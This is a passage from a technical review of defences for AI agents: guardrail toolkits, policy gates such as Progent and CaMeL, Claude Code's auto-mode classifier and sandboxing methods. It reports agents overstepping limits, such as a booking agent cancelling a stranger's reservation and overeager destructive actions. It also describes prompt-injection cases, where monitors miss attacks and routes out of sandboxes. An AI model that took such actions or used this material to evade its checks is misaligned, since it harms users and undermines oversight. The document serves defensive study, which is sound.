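For fact-checking, the model had to judge whether a passage supported an answer. The test used MS MARCO, a collection of questions with passages and answers, and half of the answers had been altered so that the passage no longer supported them. Both OpenAI models were right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A separate rail checked for invented facts by comparing several answers to the same question, on the theory that a model rarely invents the same thing twice. With this rail, GPT-3.5 Turbo properly handled 95% of 20 questions with a false premise, up from 65%.

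Rebedea and colleagues advised developers not to rely on the toolkit alone, especially for safety, and to combine it with a model that has its own safety training.

### Two engines

NeMo Guardrails now has two engines that read the same configuration files. LLMRails, the original, runs all five kinds of rail and keeps track of the conversation between turns. IORails is faster because it calls each check directly instead of running a Colang flow. It keeps nothing from one request to the next and has no dialog, retrieval or execution rails. NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support* recommends an entry point that chooses IORails when the configuration allows it and LLMRails otherwise.

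Most of the ready-made text checks work on both IORails and LLMRails. IORails runs 33 of the 34 input checks and 29 of the 36 output checks in NVIDIA's catalogue. But the dialog flows that set the toolkit apart work only on LLMRails, and the built-in checks on a model's tool calls work only on IORails. A developer who wants dialog flows and tool-call checks in one configuration has to check actions through execution rails instead.

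The fallback can also switch off a control without anyone noticing. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* warns that a typo in the name of a tool check makes the configuration unsuitable for IORails. The toolkit then falls back to LLMRails, which does not run the check, and the only sign is a warning in the log. Developers can set an option that stops the program at startup instead. The toolkit always stops with an error for a newer group of checks, which developers assign to individual tools.

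Both engines can run several checks on a message in parallel. This is risky when a check rewrites text, because timing then determines whether another check receives the original or the changed message. NVIDIA recommends running such checks in sequence, and IORails does so automatically. IORails can also start the main model while the input checks are running, then discard the reply if a check blocks the message. If 2% of requests are unsafe, as in NVIDIA's example, a company using this option pays for some discarded text on those requests and saves waiting time on the rest. The option does not work for streamed replies.

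The toolkit sends a streamed reply to the output checks in chunks. One setting sends each chunk to the user before the check finishes, which is faster, but the user may see text that the check then rejects. The toolkit does not allow this setting with a check that masks data, since it cannot mask what it has already sent. On both engines, the output checks cover the final answer but not the model's reasoning.

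### What the checks cost in time

NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* reports latency for a company chatbot built on Llama 3.1 70B. NVIDIA wrote or collected the 215 test conversations itself, and about a tenth of them had several turns.

| Checks in use | Average time per reply | Policy violations detected |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a system prompt | 0.91 s | 75% |
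| Content safety on input and output | 1.29 s | 83% |
| Content safety and jailbreak detection | 1.36 s | 89% |
| Content safety, jailbreak detection and topic control | 1.44 s | 99% |

Running all the checks adds about half a second, or 58%, to the response time. That is acceptable for most chatbots, but the delay would add up for an agent that makes dozens of model calls and runs the same checks on every one. The configurations contain no dialog flows, so they avoid the extra calls that tripled the response time in 2023.

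The detection figures are weaker evidence because NVIDIA chose both the policies and the test conversations, and each added check addresses one of those policies. The table also leaves out the false alarm rate, so the 99% is hard to interpret.

### Rules that people can read and test

The best argument for written rules is that a company usually knows what its agent is for, even when it cannot list everything that might go wrong. Someone in the returns department can read the refund flow and notice that the period should be 60 days, which would be impossible to do by looking at a classifier's weights. Correcting the period takes one edit, and NVIDIA similarly says in its introduction to the toolkit that a critical new rule needs only a few lines of code.

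Developers can also test the fixed and estimated parts separately. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.22.0 describe a stand-in model for tests that do not call a real one. With it, a developer can test the rule exactly by supplying the form "ask for refund" and confirming that the agent refuses on day 31. To estimate how often a real model assigns the right form, developers can use the toolkit's evaluation tool, which runs a set of conversations and measures how many comply with the policy.

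Recent evidence comes from *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026), which describes a guardrail without dialog flows that Uber runs in production for customer-facing agents. For each agent, developers maintain plain-language lists of what it should and should not handle, and a model compares both the user's message and the agent's final response with those lists.

Pal and colleagues considered four ways of enforcing an agent's intended function:

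- Comparing each message with stored examples was the fastest. It coped badly with new kinds of request, and somebody had to maintain the examples for every agent.
- A classifier trained on examples from particular agents did well on those agents and worse on others, so it needed retraining as agents changed.
- A combination of stored examples and a language model was accurate but required two systems.
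- A language model with the written lists in its prompt was rated as accurate as the combination and was much simpler to run.

Uber chose the last of these. The comparison uses ratings such as "low" and "high", without measurements, so it is better evidence of what Uber's engineers found workable than of how much the methods differ. It still gives some reason for caution about NeMo's shortcut of skipping the model and taking the closest example.

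The study has proper figures on a different question, how to write the specification. Pal and colleagues built a benchmark around four agents that handle office work, Slack, banking and travel. They ran the same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 2,000 messages, about half of which it should have blocked.

| What the model received | Attacks caught | Out-of-scope messages caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
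| A general description of the agent | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| A list of permitted requests and responses | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| The same list after one revision | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| Only a list of forbidden ones | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Both lists | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

Open attacks were fairly easy to recognise even from a general description. The harder cases were competent, harmless-looking requests meant for a different agent, such as a hotel booking sent to a bank's agent. A list of forbidden requests is nearly useless against these because it would have to cover everything outside the agent's job, while a list of permitted requests only has to cover the job itself.

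Using both lists reduced missed messages from 47 to 20 but raised false alarms from 36 to 82. Pal and colleagues conclude that the second list adds nothing useful, but its value depends on the agent. The extra false alarms aren't worth it for an agent that answers questions about opening hours, but they may be for one that transfers money.

The benchmark probably overstates how well the method works, because its labels follow the same lists of permitted requests that the guardrail uses. It therefore includes little of the disagreement about what an agent should do that is common in real companies. More reassuringly, Pal and colleagues report that in production, across various agents, the guardrail wrongly blocks less than 1% of legitimate traffic and wrongly allows less than 2% of the traffic it should block. It is also fast, partly because the model generates only one token. On a single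 accelerator, nine out of ten checks took about 60 milliseconds or less, excluding network time.

In another test, other language models attacked the guardrail over several turns. It blocked more than 85% of the strongest model's attacks even when the attacker had the full list of permitted requests, and at least 90% in the other conditions. The attacking models refused to take part 17% to 71% of the time on the first turn, so a willing attacker might do better.

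### Requests that no flow foresees

Rules that match exact words have a serious weakness, because customers will phrase things in ways the developer never thought of. The first greeting flow in NVIDIA's *Dialog Rails* responds only to "hi" and "hello". Once the developer switches on the language model, "hello there!" also starts that flow, and the model writes its own answer to "how are you?", which no flow covers.

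Canonical forms therefore handle new wordings of a familiar request reasonably well if the developer supplies enough examples. In the 2023 banking test, text-davinci-003 found the right form for 50% of messages when the index held one example per intent, 65% with three, and 77% with all the examples.

The two systems handle unplanned requests in opposite ways. In a NeMo dialog rail, the model generates its own next step when no flow matches, so the developer's rules have the least influence in the conversations the developer did not anticipate. The separate topic-control check can limit this by rejecting messages outside the agent's subject. Uber's list of permitted requests blocks everything else, which is safer but can turn away customers with legitimate requests. Pal and colleagues say that incomplete lists often have this effect in practice. Their benchmark would hardly reveal it, since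 a legitimate request missing from the list would not carry the label "harmless".

Uber handles this by continually revising the list. A new guardrail first runs on real traffic without blocking anything, and developers add the legitimate requests it would have rejected. After launch, people review disputed decisions, and each revised list must pass tests on examples that weren't used to revise it. On such examples, one round of revision raised the share of out-of-scope messages caught from about 82% to 94%. The lists will never be complete, but a developer can see what is missing and add it the same day, subject to review.

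When a message combined a proper request with an improper one, the guardrail blocked the entire message 92% of the time, so a customer who added an improper request to a valid booking would usually get neither. The guardrail also checks each turn separately and has no access to the tool calls the agent makes between the user's message and the final response. Pal and colleagues plan to extend it to whole conversations and to check tool calls before they run.

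## The case for checking actions instead of text

An agent usually does harm through its tool calls, such as issuing a refund or making a booking, and Uber's guardrail does not yet check these calls.

Suppose a coding agent proposes to delete a folder called `data`. The command is the same whether the folder holds temporary files or the only copy of a customer database, so a classifier that scores its wording has little evidence of how much harm it would do. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) raises this objection to Llama Guard, whose verdict on a delete command depends on the surrounding text and not on whether anyone can undo the deletion. A check on the action can compare the folder's path with the places where the agent may delete things and find out whether a backup exists. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a checker that receives a code repository's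 current status before a command that could discard uncommitted changes.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for checking tool calls. An agent affects the outside world only through tool calls, and each call has a fixed structure, with a name and typed arguments, so a program can test it exactly. NeMo's execution rails are one place to put such a test. The decision to allow or block a call can rest on a fixed rule, a record of where the data came from, or the judgement of a person or a model.

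### Fixed rules: Progent

Progent is a policy gate. Each of its rules names a tool, allows or forbids it under certain conditions, and specifies what happens after a refusal. For a customer who demands $10,000 back on a $149 order, the rule might be:

```
allow issue_refund
  when { order_id == "A1042", amount <= 149 }
  fallback return "Refunds: order A1042 only, up to $149."
```

For each call, Progent collects the rules for that tool and tests the rules that forbid calls before those that allow them. The first rule whose conditions hold determines whether the call is allowed, and if none holds, Progent blocks the call. It therefore blocks a $10,000 refund or a refund on somebody else's order, however persuasive the customer was. The fallback for a blocked call can end the run, ask the user or, as here, return a message so that the agent can continue with the rest of its task.

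Google's engineers describe a $500 purchase limit that applies to every task. The rules in Progent, a system by Shi and colleagues, are tighter because each set is written for one task. Nobody could write them all by hand, so a language model writes them from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside, and revises them as the agent learns more.

In the running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack, so the model proposes allowing the agent to read email and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows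 the agent to send email, so the forwarding call fails.

The planted text might also fool the model that writes the policy. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy with the current one using an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. The new policy takes effect automatically only if it allows no tool calls that the current one forbids. Any expansion needs a person's approval. In the tests, only 6% of updates were expansions, so people would rarely have to decide.

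Most of the evidence for these systems comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, Slack, travel and office tasks and plants injections in the results of tool calls. With GPT-4o as the agent, 39.9% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents still completed about as many of their legitimate tasks as they did without Progent. These runs automatically approved every policy expansion to imitate a careless user, so the low rates do not depend on a careful one. The initial policy alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person with good security awareness reviewed every policy, no attack succeeded.

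Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards one legitimate hotel instead of another. The agent is permitted to choose either hotel, so no permission rule would catch these attacks. How much Progent helps also depends on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it.

### Tracking where data came from: CaMeL

A rule about a tool's arguments works when somebody knows the right values in advance. But if an employee asks an agent to send a returns form to the address in a supplier's latest email, almost any address could be the right one. Someone who has tampered with the email can change the address and divert the form while the agent still calls the right tool, `send_email`.

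Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) addresses interference with both the agent's choice of actions and the data it passes to them. Willison (2025) explains the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. CaMeL extends Willison's 2023 proposal for an agent with two models.

The privileged model receives the employee's request and the list of tools, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It never reads the email. The quarantined model reads the email but has no tools, and it can only return a value of the type the program asks for. In simplified form, the program might be:

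```
email = get_latest_email(sender="supplier")
address = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Where should the form go?", email, EmailAddress)
form = get_file("returns.pdf")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=form)
```

CaMeL's interpreter then runs the program. The email can't add lines to the program, because the privileged model wrote it without reading the email. But the email can still determine the value of `address`, so the interpreter attaches tags called capabilities to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) says these tags record the value's sources and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags, so `address` is marked as coming from an outside email.

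Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that receives the tool, its arguments and their tags and allows or denies the call. The policy for `send_email` could require a recipient the company already trusts. If the supplier's address is unknown, CaMeL can refuse the call or ask the employee. Sandbox permissions are too coarse for this. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) observes that a sandbox that permits email also permits an email that leaks data, whereas CaMeL can decide based on the data's origin. The paper treats the two controls as complementary.

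*SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a rival system, tested CaMeL and Progent on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, while at least 20 succeeded against Progent. But CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for Progent. Both systems ran through adapters, which may have reduced the number of tasks they completed.

Two other reruns separate the effect of the policies from that of the rest of the design. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran the 16 banking tasks three times each, and *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports results on the 21 Slack tasks.

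| Rerun | Model | Completed without policies | Completed with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues, banking | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| *Language-Based Agent Control*, Slack | Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| *Language-Based Agent Control*, Slack | GPT-5.4 | 17 of 21 | 5 of 21 |

Splitting the agent into two models leaves it reasonably useful, but the policies then block around half of what it could do, or more. A better model would not help much, because the policy blocks the same call whichever model wrote the program. Garby and colleagues quote the Slack study's explanation that many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". Letting users approve blocked calls would recover some of these tasks, but users would have to answer more prompts.

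On the banking tasks, the policies added little measured security. CaMeL blocked the attack in every finished run with policies on, while 5 of 622 finished runs ended in a successful attack with policies off. This is partly because 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack need a tool call that would never appear in a program written for the user's task, so the two-model design defeats them without any policy. The benchmark is a weaker test of attacks that only alter a value, the kind the policies exist to stop. A company that cannot accept strict policies for every action might still apply them to payments and outgoing email and relax them elsewhere.

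Origin tracking can't stop an attack contained in a file the user told the agent to act on. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file and the bill is fraudulent, the agent is following its instructions, and the bill comes from the file the user specified. Of 1,296 attempted attacks on Garby and colleagues' own agent, two succeeded, both of this type. CaMeL's developers encountered the same case in their evaluation and consider it outside what the system is meant to stop.

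CaMeL's policies also apply to one tool call at a time, but some requirements cover the whole run. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket resolved or escalated before the agent finishes. Their extension checks the complete program against such requirements before any tool runs. If it finds a path that breaks one, it returns that path to the privileged model, which can repair the program.

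The guarantee also doesn't automatically extend to teams of agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that a team can be vulnerable even when every member runs CaMeL. Their extended version, which preserves the record of origin when agents pass work to each other, did better. It completed fewer tasks, but the reduction tended to be smaller with stronger models.

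### Asking a person

The person an agent works for is the most obvious judge of its actions. Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked the user before it wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%.

A high approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless, since most commands are harmless. But people may pay less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grows, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. In each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

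The testers worked on code that wasn't theirs, so they had less to lose than a developer with a production database, and engineers at work may be more attentive. The decline over the session is more informative because it is what we would expect from approval fatigue. It also fits how people behave outside the study. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that approve some shell commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything.

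Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a user may reject a plan for being poor rather than dangerous. Still, users seem to give more thought to one request about a whole plan than to many requests about its steps.

Being attentive doesn't help users who can't read the command. In its Cowork product, Anthropic does not expect office workers to judge shell commands and relies instead on fixed limits around the agent.

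### Asking a model: Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, run without a check. Edits inside the project folder also skip the classifier, because the user can review and reverse them through version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier.

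The classifier, a language model with a written list of what to block, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve something. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, where any injected text would be. Without this context, if the user said "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel a job with a particular number, the classifier cannot tell whether the number came from a database or the agent guessed it.

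A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer on each action and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model evaluates the action again, this time reasoning before it decides.

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Filter and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
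| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate is equivalent to the 83% recall that Anthropic usually quotes. Because it comes from only 52 actions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

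After a block, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the harness returns the decision to a person.

Anthropic's August 2026 figures are the best available comparison of auto mode with human approval. In a study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had blocked. The 89% doesn't show that the classifier has improved on its earlier 83%, because the study used obviously dangerous commands and the earlier test used actions Claude had actually attempted.

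Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier on synthetic examples of sabotage and data theft. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the environment. In another commissioned test, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. The average success rate against the same models without auto mode was only 0.09%, so the models' own resistance mostly explains that result.

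New Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have run in auto mode by default since August 14. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its apps on those plans, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Both the default and the advice are reasonable given the figures, because auto mode is much better than a tired user but may well be worse than a careful one.

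### AgentTrust and AgentWall

Independent developers have built checkers that work with several agents. Yang's AgentTrust combines 170 rules with a tracker that looks for seven dangerous sequences of actions, such as reading a password file and then sending data out. It can call a language model for unclear cases. It returns a verdict of allow, warn, block or review, and defaults to review if the language model is unavailable. It can also suggest a safer replacement for a command it stopped.

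Yang wrote 300 test scenarios in six categories of risk, and AgentTrust gave the expected verdict in 95.0% of them. It reached 96.7% on another 630 scenarios, but Yang had patched the rules before that test and does not present the result as performance on unseen cases. Verdict accuracy combines missed attacks and false alarms, so a buyer would need the two rates separately.

*AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes a simpler program that uses a policy file to decide whether to allow an action, deny it or ask the user. Aravind tested it on 14 tool calls, and it made the expected decision on 13, with an average delay of 0.2 milliseconds. The test shows that the program works, but it gives very little evidence of how often it would fail, because it used only 14 calls and the developer chose them.

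AgentWall's one error was blocking the deletion of a temporary folder when it should have asked first. A rule against deleting the entire disk matched the beginning of the command, because every full path on the machine starts with the same slash. A program can compare the amount in a refund call with a limit, but a shell command is one long string, so checking it means interpreting text again, with some of the same problems as a word filter.

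### What an agent can reach and what it may do there

In August 2026, ABC Australia reported that a consumer agent powered by Claude, asked to book a gym class, cancelled a stranger's place without being told to. The gym's booking system did not check who owned a reservation.

The Coalition for Secure AI, or CoSAI (2026), uses this case to distinguish whether an agent can reach a resource from what it has authority to do there. The gym agent had proper access to the booking system and never left its permitted environment, so a sandbox would have made no difference. Its permission covered the cancellation function but did not specify whose reservations it could cancel. CoSAI recommends tying each permission to a particular user, action, resource and set of conditions. When one agent delegates work to another, the second should never get more authority than the first had.

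A policy gate can enforce this only if it can determine whose reservation the agent is cancelling. If the cancellation call contains a member's name, a Progent rule can require it to match the user's. If the call contains only a reservation number, the gate must look up the owner or restrict the agent to numbers already known to be the user's. The gym's own software is a better place for the check, since it has the ownership records and would apply the rule to every caller, human or not.

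### Who writes the rules

The main objection to all of these checks is that somebody has to specify what is allowed. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users have to write and maintain security policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, admits he finds such policies hard to think through and is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to do it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Progent, whose guarantees are only as good as its policies.

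Progent's policy-writing model is a partial answer, and the 2.5% attack success rate from initial policies alone suggests that models write good policies when the request is clear. Vague requests are harder, because "Sort out my inbox" could justify deleting, forwarding or replying to almost anything. Shi and colleagues accept that an ambiguous task can produce a policy that is too broad. The user then has to approve any later expansion of the policy, and the user's attention is already the weak point, although a few such requests are easier to take seriously than a prompt for every command.

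Open-ended work is also hard for CaMeL, because the privileged model has to write its program before it knows what the agent will find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) measured the programs written for agents that operate a computer through its screen. They averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo. About 24 of the 40 branches depended on a language model's answer at run time, so much of the agent's path was still undecided when the program was written. More generally, Kim and colleagues note that letting an agent choose its own workflow makes it more useful but gives attackers more to redirect.

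The objection is much weaker when an agent has a few consequential tools with clear arguments. A shop needs rules only for refunds, exchanges and address changes, not for every sentence its agent might write. It can leave read-only tools open, as Shi and colleagues did in their AgentDojo tests. The objection is much stronger for an agent that uses a screen. Nearly everything it does is a click or a keystroke, so the tool's name gives almost no information about the action's effect, and a rule would have to depend on which button is under the pointer. Progent does not yet support such agents. Shi and colleagues suggest that future rules could confine clicks to the part of the screen that belongs to a permitted application.

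## The case for confining the agent: sandboxed execution

Nobody can write good rules in advance for every shell command or click. A sandbox avoids part of this problem by limiting what a command can reach, so the software doesn't have to work out what the command means. For example, an attempt to delete a folder fails if the folder is outside the area where the agent may write, however the command is worded.

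Builders of sandboxes assume that the model will eventually do the wrong thing, either because an attacker misled it or because it made a mistake. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), Microsoft describes coming to this view after running an agent on production systems for a year. Anthropic divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do, or the "blast radius". Better training and classifiers have made failures less likely, but companies are giving agents more access, which increases the possible damage unless a sandbox caps it.

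### What separates the agent's code from the machine

A program on Linux opens files, starts other programs and connects to the network by making requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. There are about 340 kinds of request, known as system calls. According to shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026), the kernel contains tens of millions of lines of code, and a bug in the handling of any call could let a hostile program take over the machine. Isolation methods differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the agent's code can reach.

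Most of the start-up times below come from Wang and Zheng (2026), whose paper *Sandlock* presents their own sandbox. They benchmarked only Sandlock and Docker, so the other times are rough.

| Method | What stands between the code and the host | Start-up time | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | Rules in the host's kernel on files, connections and system calls | 6–30 ms | Claude Code, Codex CLI, Cursor |
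| Container | A restricted view of the machine and a filter on system calls | 300 ms | Daytona's default installation |
| gVisor | A second kernel that runs as an ordinary program | 200 ms | Code execution in claude.ai |
| WebAssembly | A runtime with only the functions the developer supplies | Very short | Capsule |
| Virtual machine | A separate kernel and the processor's own memory protection | 100 ms for a small one | AWS Lambda, Claude Cowork, Azure SRE Agent |

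**Process restrictions** use operating system tools. On macOS, Seatbelt confines a program to the files and connections that a profile allows. On Linux, bubblewrap gives a program its own view of the file system and network, Landlock denies access to files and ports outside a list, and seccomp blocks chosen system calls. Sandlock combines Landlock and seccomp and needs no administrator rights. It adds about 5 milliseconds to a command, and a Redis database ran as fast inside it as outside. The short delay matters because an agent may run dozens of commands a minute, and developers would notice a third of a second added to each.

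These restrictions suit a developer's own computer, where the main worry is a helpful agent that reads the wrong file or writes in the wrong place. They are weaker against hostile code because every permitted system call still runs in the host's kernel. Wang and Zheng say Sandlock is not meant to stop attacks that exploit kernel bugs, and they recommend a small virtual machine for running hostile code from many customers.

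**Containers** hide the host's other processes, files and network connections, and can cap memory and processor use. Docker's default filter also blocks 40 to 50 system calls. Each container comes with an image of all the software it needs, which is convenient for teams that already use Docker, but the image must be maintained. In Wang and Zheng's test, Redis ran at about 76% of its normal speed in Docker. Containers also share the host's kernel, including any bugs in it. According to shayon.dev, container isolation is adequate for code that somebody has written and reviewed, but not for untrusted code from many customers.

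**gVisor**, from Google, handles most system calls in its own kernel, written in Go. It implements about 200 of Linux's calls but uses only about 70 on the host. To escape, an attacker would need to exploit a bug in gVisor and then find a way out through that smaller set. Handling calls this way slows programs that read and write a lot, and some build tools don't work properly. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that in a healthcare deployment, gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection and made sequential file reads 20–40% slower. This hardly affected response times, because the agent waited 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each answer from the model.

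**WebAssembly** code cannot make system calls. It can only call functions that the surrounding program supplies, so it cannot read files unless that program supplies a function for reading them. It starts quickly and needs little memory, but developers have to compile programs for it. Python now runs on it, with popular packages such as NumPy and pandas, which makes it a reasonable choice for an agent that only needs to do calculations. But a coding agent has to run whatever tools a project already uses, and many of those do not work on WebAssembly.

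Each **virtual machine** has its own kernel, and the processor keeps its memory separate from the host's. To escape, an attacker would have to break the hypervisor, which manages the virtual machine, or the program that emulates its devices. Both are much smaller than the Linux kernel. A microVM is a virtual machine without support for old hardware, so it starts quickly. An operator can also prepare a virtual machine, save its state and start copies in milliseconds. According to *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), Amazon runs customers' code in microVMs, as do E2B and Vercel, which rent out sandboxes for agents. Virtual machines use more memory than the other methods.

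A stronger isolation method does not guarantee a stronger product. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) tested three microVM products, gVisor and a container product on one server. In a demanding workload, the microVMs used 8, 13 and 25 different system calls on the host, gVisor used 41 and the container used 62. The order changed when they checked for 14 features associated with past kernel attacks or container escapes. Code in gVisor could reach 5 of them, code in the microVMs 7, 11 and 12, and code in the container 11. Code that can reach a feature may not be able to exploit it, and success would depend partly on the kernel version inside the sandbox. Still, these results are a good reason not to choose a product only because it uses a microVM.

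The products also differ in maintenance. By default, one of the microVM products installed a version of its isolation software that its developers had not changed for 399 days. Andronchik and Lokhmakov do not rank the products overall, because the choice depends on which risks matter most to the operator.

### Folders, network access and credentials

Prasakis distinguishes the boundary between the sandbox and the host from the boundary between the sandbox and the network. The methods above mostly protect the host. Even a perfect virtual machine with an open internet connection cannot protect a customer database stored inside it. Network limits protect the data inside the sandbox, and they protect other people's systems from the agent.

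Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that file limits and network limits depend on each other. A compromised agent with free access to the network could send out the developer's private keys, and one with free access to files could change the system to give itself a network connection.

The first decision is which of the host's folders to mount, or make available inside the sandbox. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. A user who wants a summary of some contracts can choose read-only so that the agent can't change them by mistake. Company administrators can also restrict which folders staff may mount.

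Egress control usually relies on a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that handles all its connections and allows only approved domains. Approving a domain lets a program use every function the domain offers, and Anthropic began treating approvals that way after data left Cowork through an approved domain. Sandlock can instead allow only certain kinds of request to certain pages of a site. To do this for encrypted connections, its proxy has to decrypt the traffic, which requires programs in the sandbox to accept the proxy's certificate.

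A list of allowed domains also does little to prevent misuse of a stolen password for a site the agent has to use. A safer design keeps the password out of the sandbox. In Claude Code on the web, which runs in Anthropic's cloud, the agent's copy of git holds only a limited credential for Anthropic's proxy. When the agent uploads code, the proxy checks the credential and confirms that the code is going to the permitted branch. It then adds the real token and forwards the request to GitHub, so hostile code in the sandbox never has access to that token. Docker's microVM sandboxes similarly store the user's Claude login on the host, according to guidance from the University of Cambridge.

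Caps on time and memory, such as the five-second limit on scripts in Google's refund agent, stop a faulty or hostile program from exhausting the machine. Linux can enforce memory limits in the kernel through control groups. Sandlock instead adds up the memory a program requests and ends the program if the total exceeds its limit. Wang and Zheng consider this sufficient for buggy code but recommend control groups for code written to exhaust the machine.

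Finally, many operators delete the sandbox after use, so a file planted in one session cannot affect the next. This also deletes any work not saved elsewhere. As a compromise, Sandlock captures all file changes and lets the developer inspect them before keeping or discarding them. It can't do the same for network requests, because they can't be undone once sent.

### A coding task in a sandbox

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test on a shop's website. The developer has turned on the sandbox and lets commands inside it run without approval. The table applies the default settings in Anthropic's *Sandboxing* as of May 2026.

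| Step | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A command searches the project for the faulty function | Succeeds | Commands can read most of the computer |
| A script corrects the function | Succeeds | The file is in the project folder |
| The agent downloads a package from a new domain | Waits for the user | The proxy allows only approved domains |
| The package's installer changes a start-up file in the home folder | Refused | Writing outside the project is not allowed |
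| The installer reads a private key in the home folder | Succeeds, unless the user has denied access | Commands can read most of the computer |
| The installer sends the key to an unknown server | Blocked unless the user approves | The proxy allows only approved domains |
| The agent runs the tests | Succeeds | They need only the project's files |
| The agent builds a Docker image | Fails | Docker does not work in this sandbox |

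The operating system applies the limits to every program that a command starts, including a package's installer. This is an advantage over asking for permission, because a developer who approves "install this package" usually doesn't know what the installer will do.

The private key is the weak point because only the network limit protects it by default. That limit might not help if the developer had already approved a domain that accepts uploads from anyone. A few lines of configuration can block access to everything in the home folder except the project, and they would be worth adding for most developers.

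The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's tools for editing files and controlling the screen have their own permissions. If a command fails because of the sandbox, as the Docker build does, the agent can ask the user to approve running it outside, though an administrator can forbid this. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default displays a warning and runs the commands without it, so a company that relies on the sandbox should change that setting.

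Many developers don't use a sandbox. In February 2026, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI shipped with their sandboxes turned off, according to shayon.dev. Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. The survey was informal and drew on Prasakis' own contacts and fellow students, so the true share could be quite different. Respondents complained about having to set everything up again inside the sandbox and move files in and out.

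### Anthropic's three patterns

Anthropic uses a different form of containment in each of its three main agent products. It chose each one based on what the agent needs to access and how well the typical user can judge its actions.

When Claude runs code in claude.ai, the chat service, it does so in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The container's files last for one session, and no code runs on the user's computer. This suits people who want a chart or a converted file, since they don't have to install anything or judge whether commands are safe. But the agent is also less useful, because it cannot work in the user's own folders or keep a workspace between sessions. Like a traditional cloud provider, Anthropic is mainly concerned here with protecting its own systems and keeping customers' data separate.

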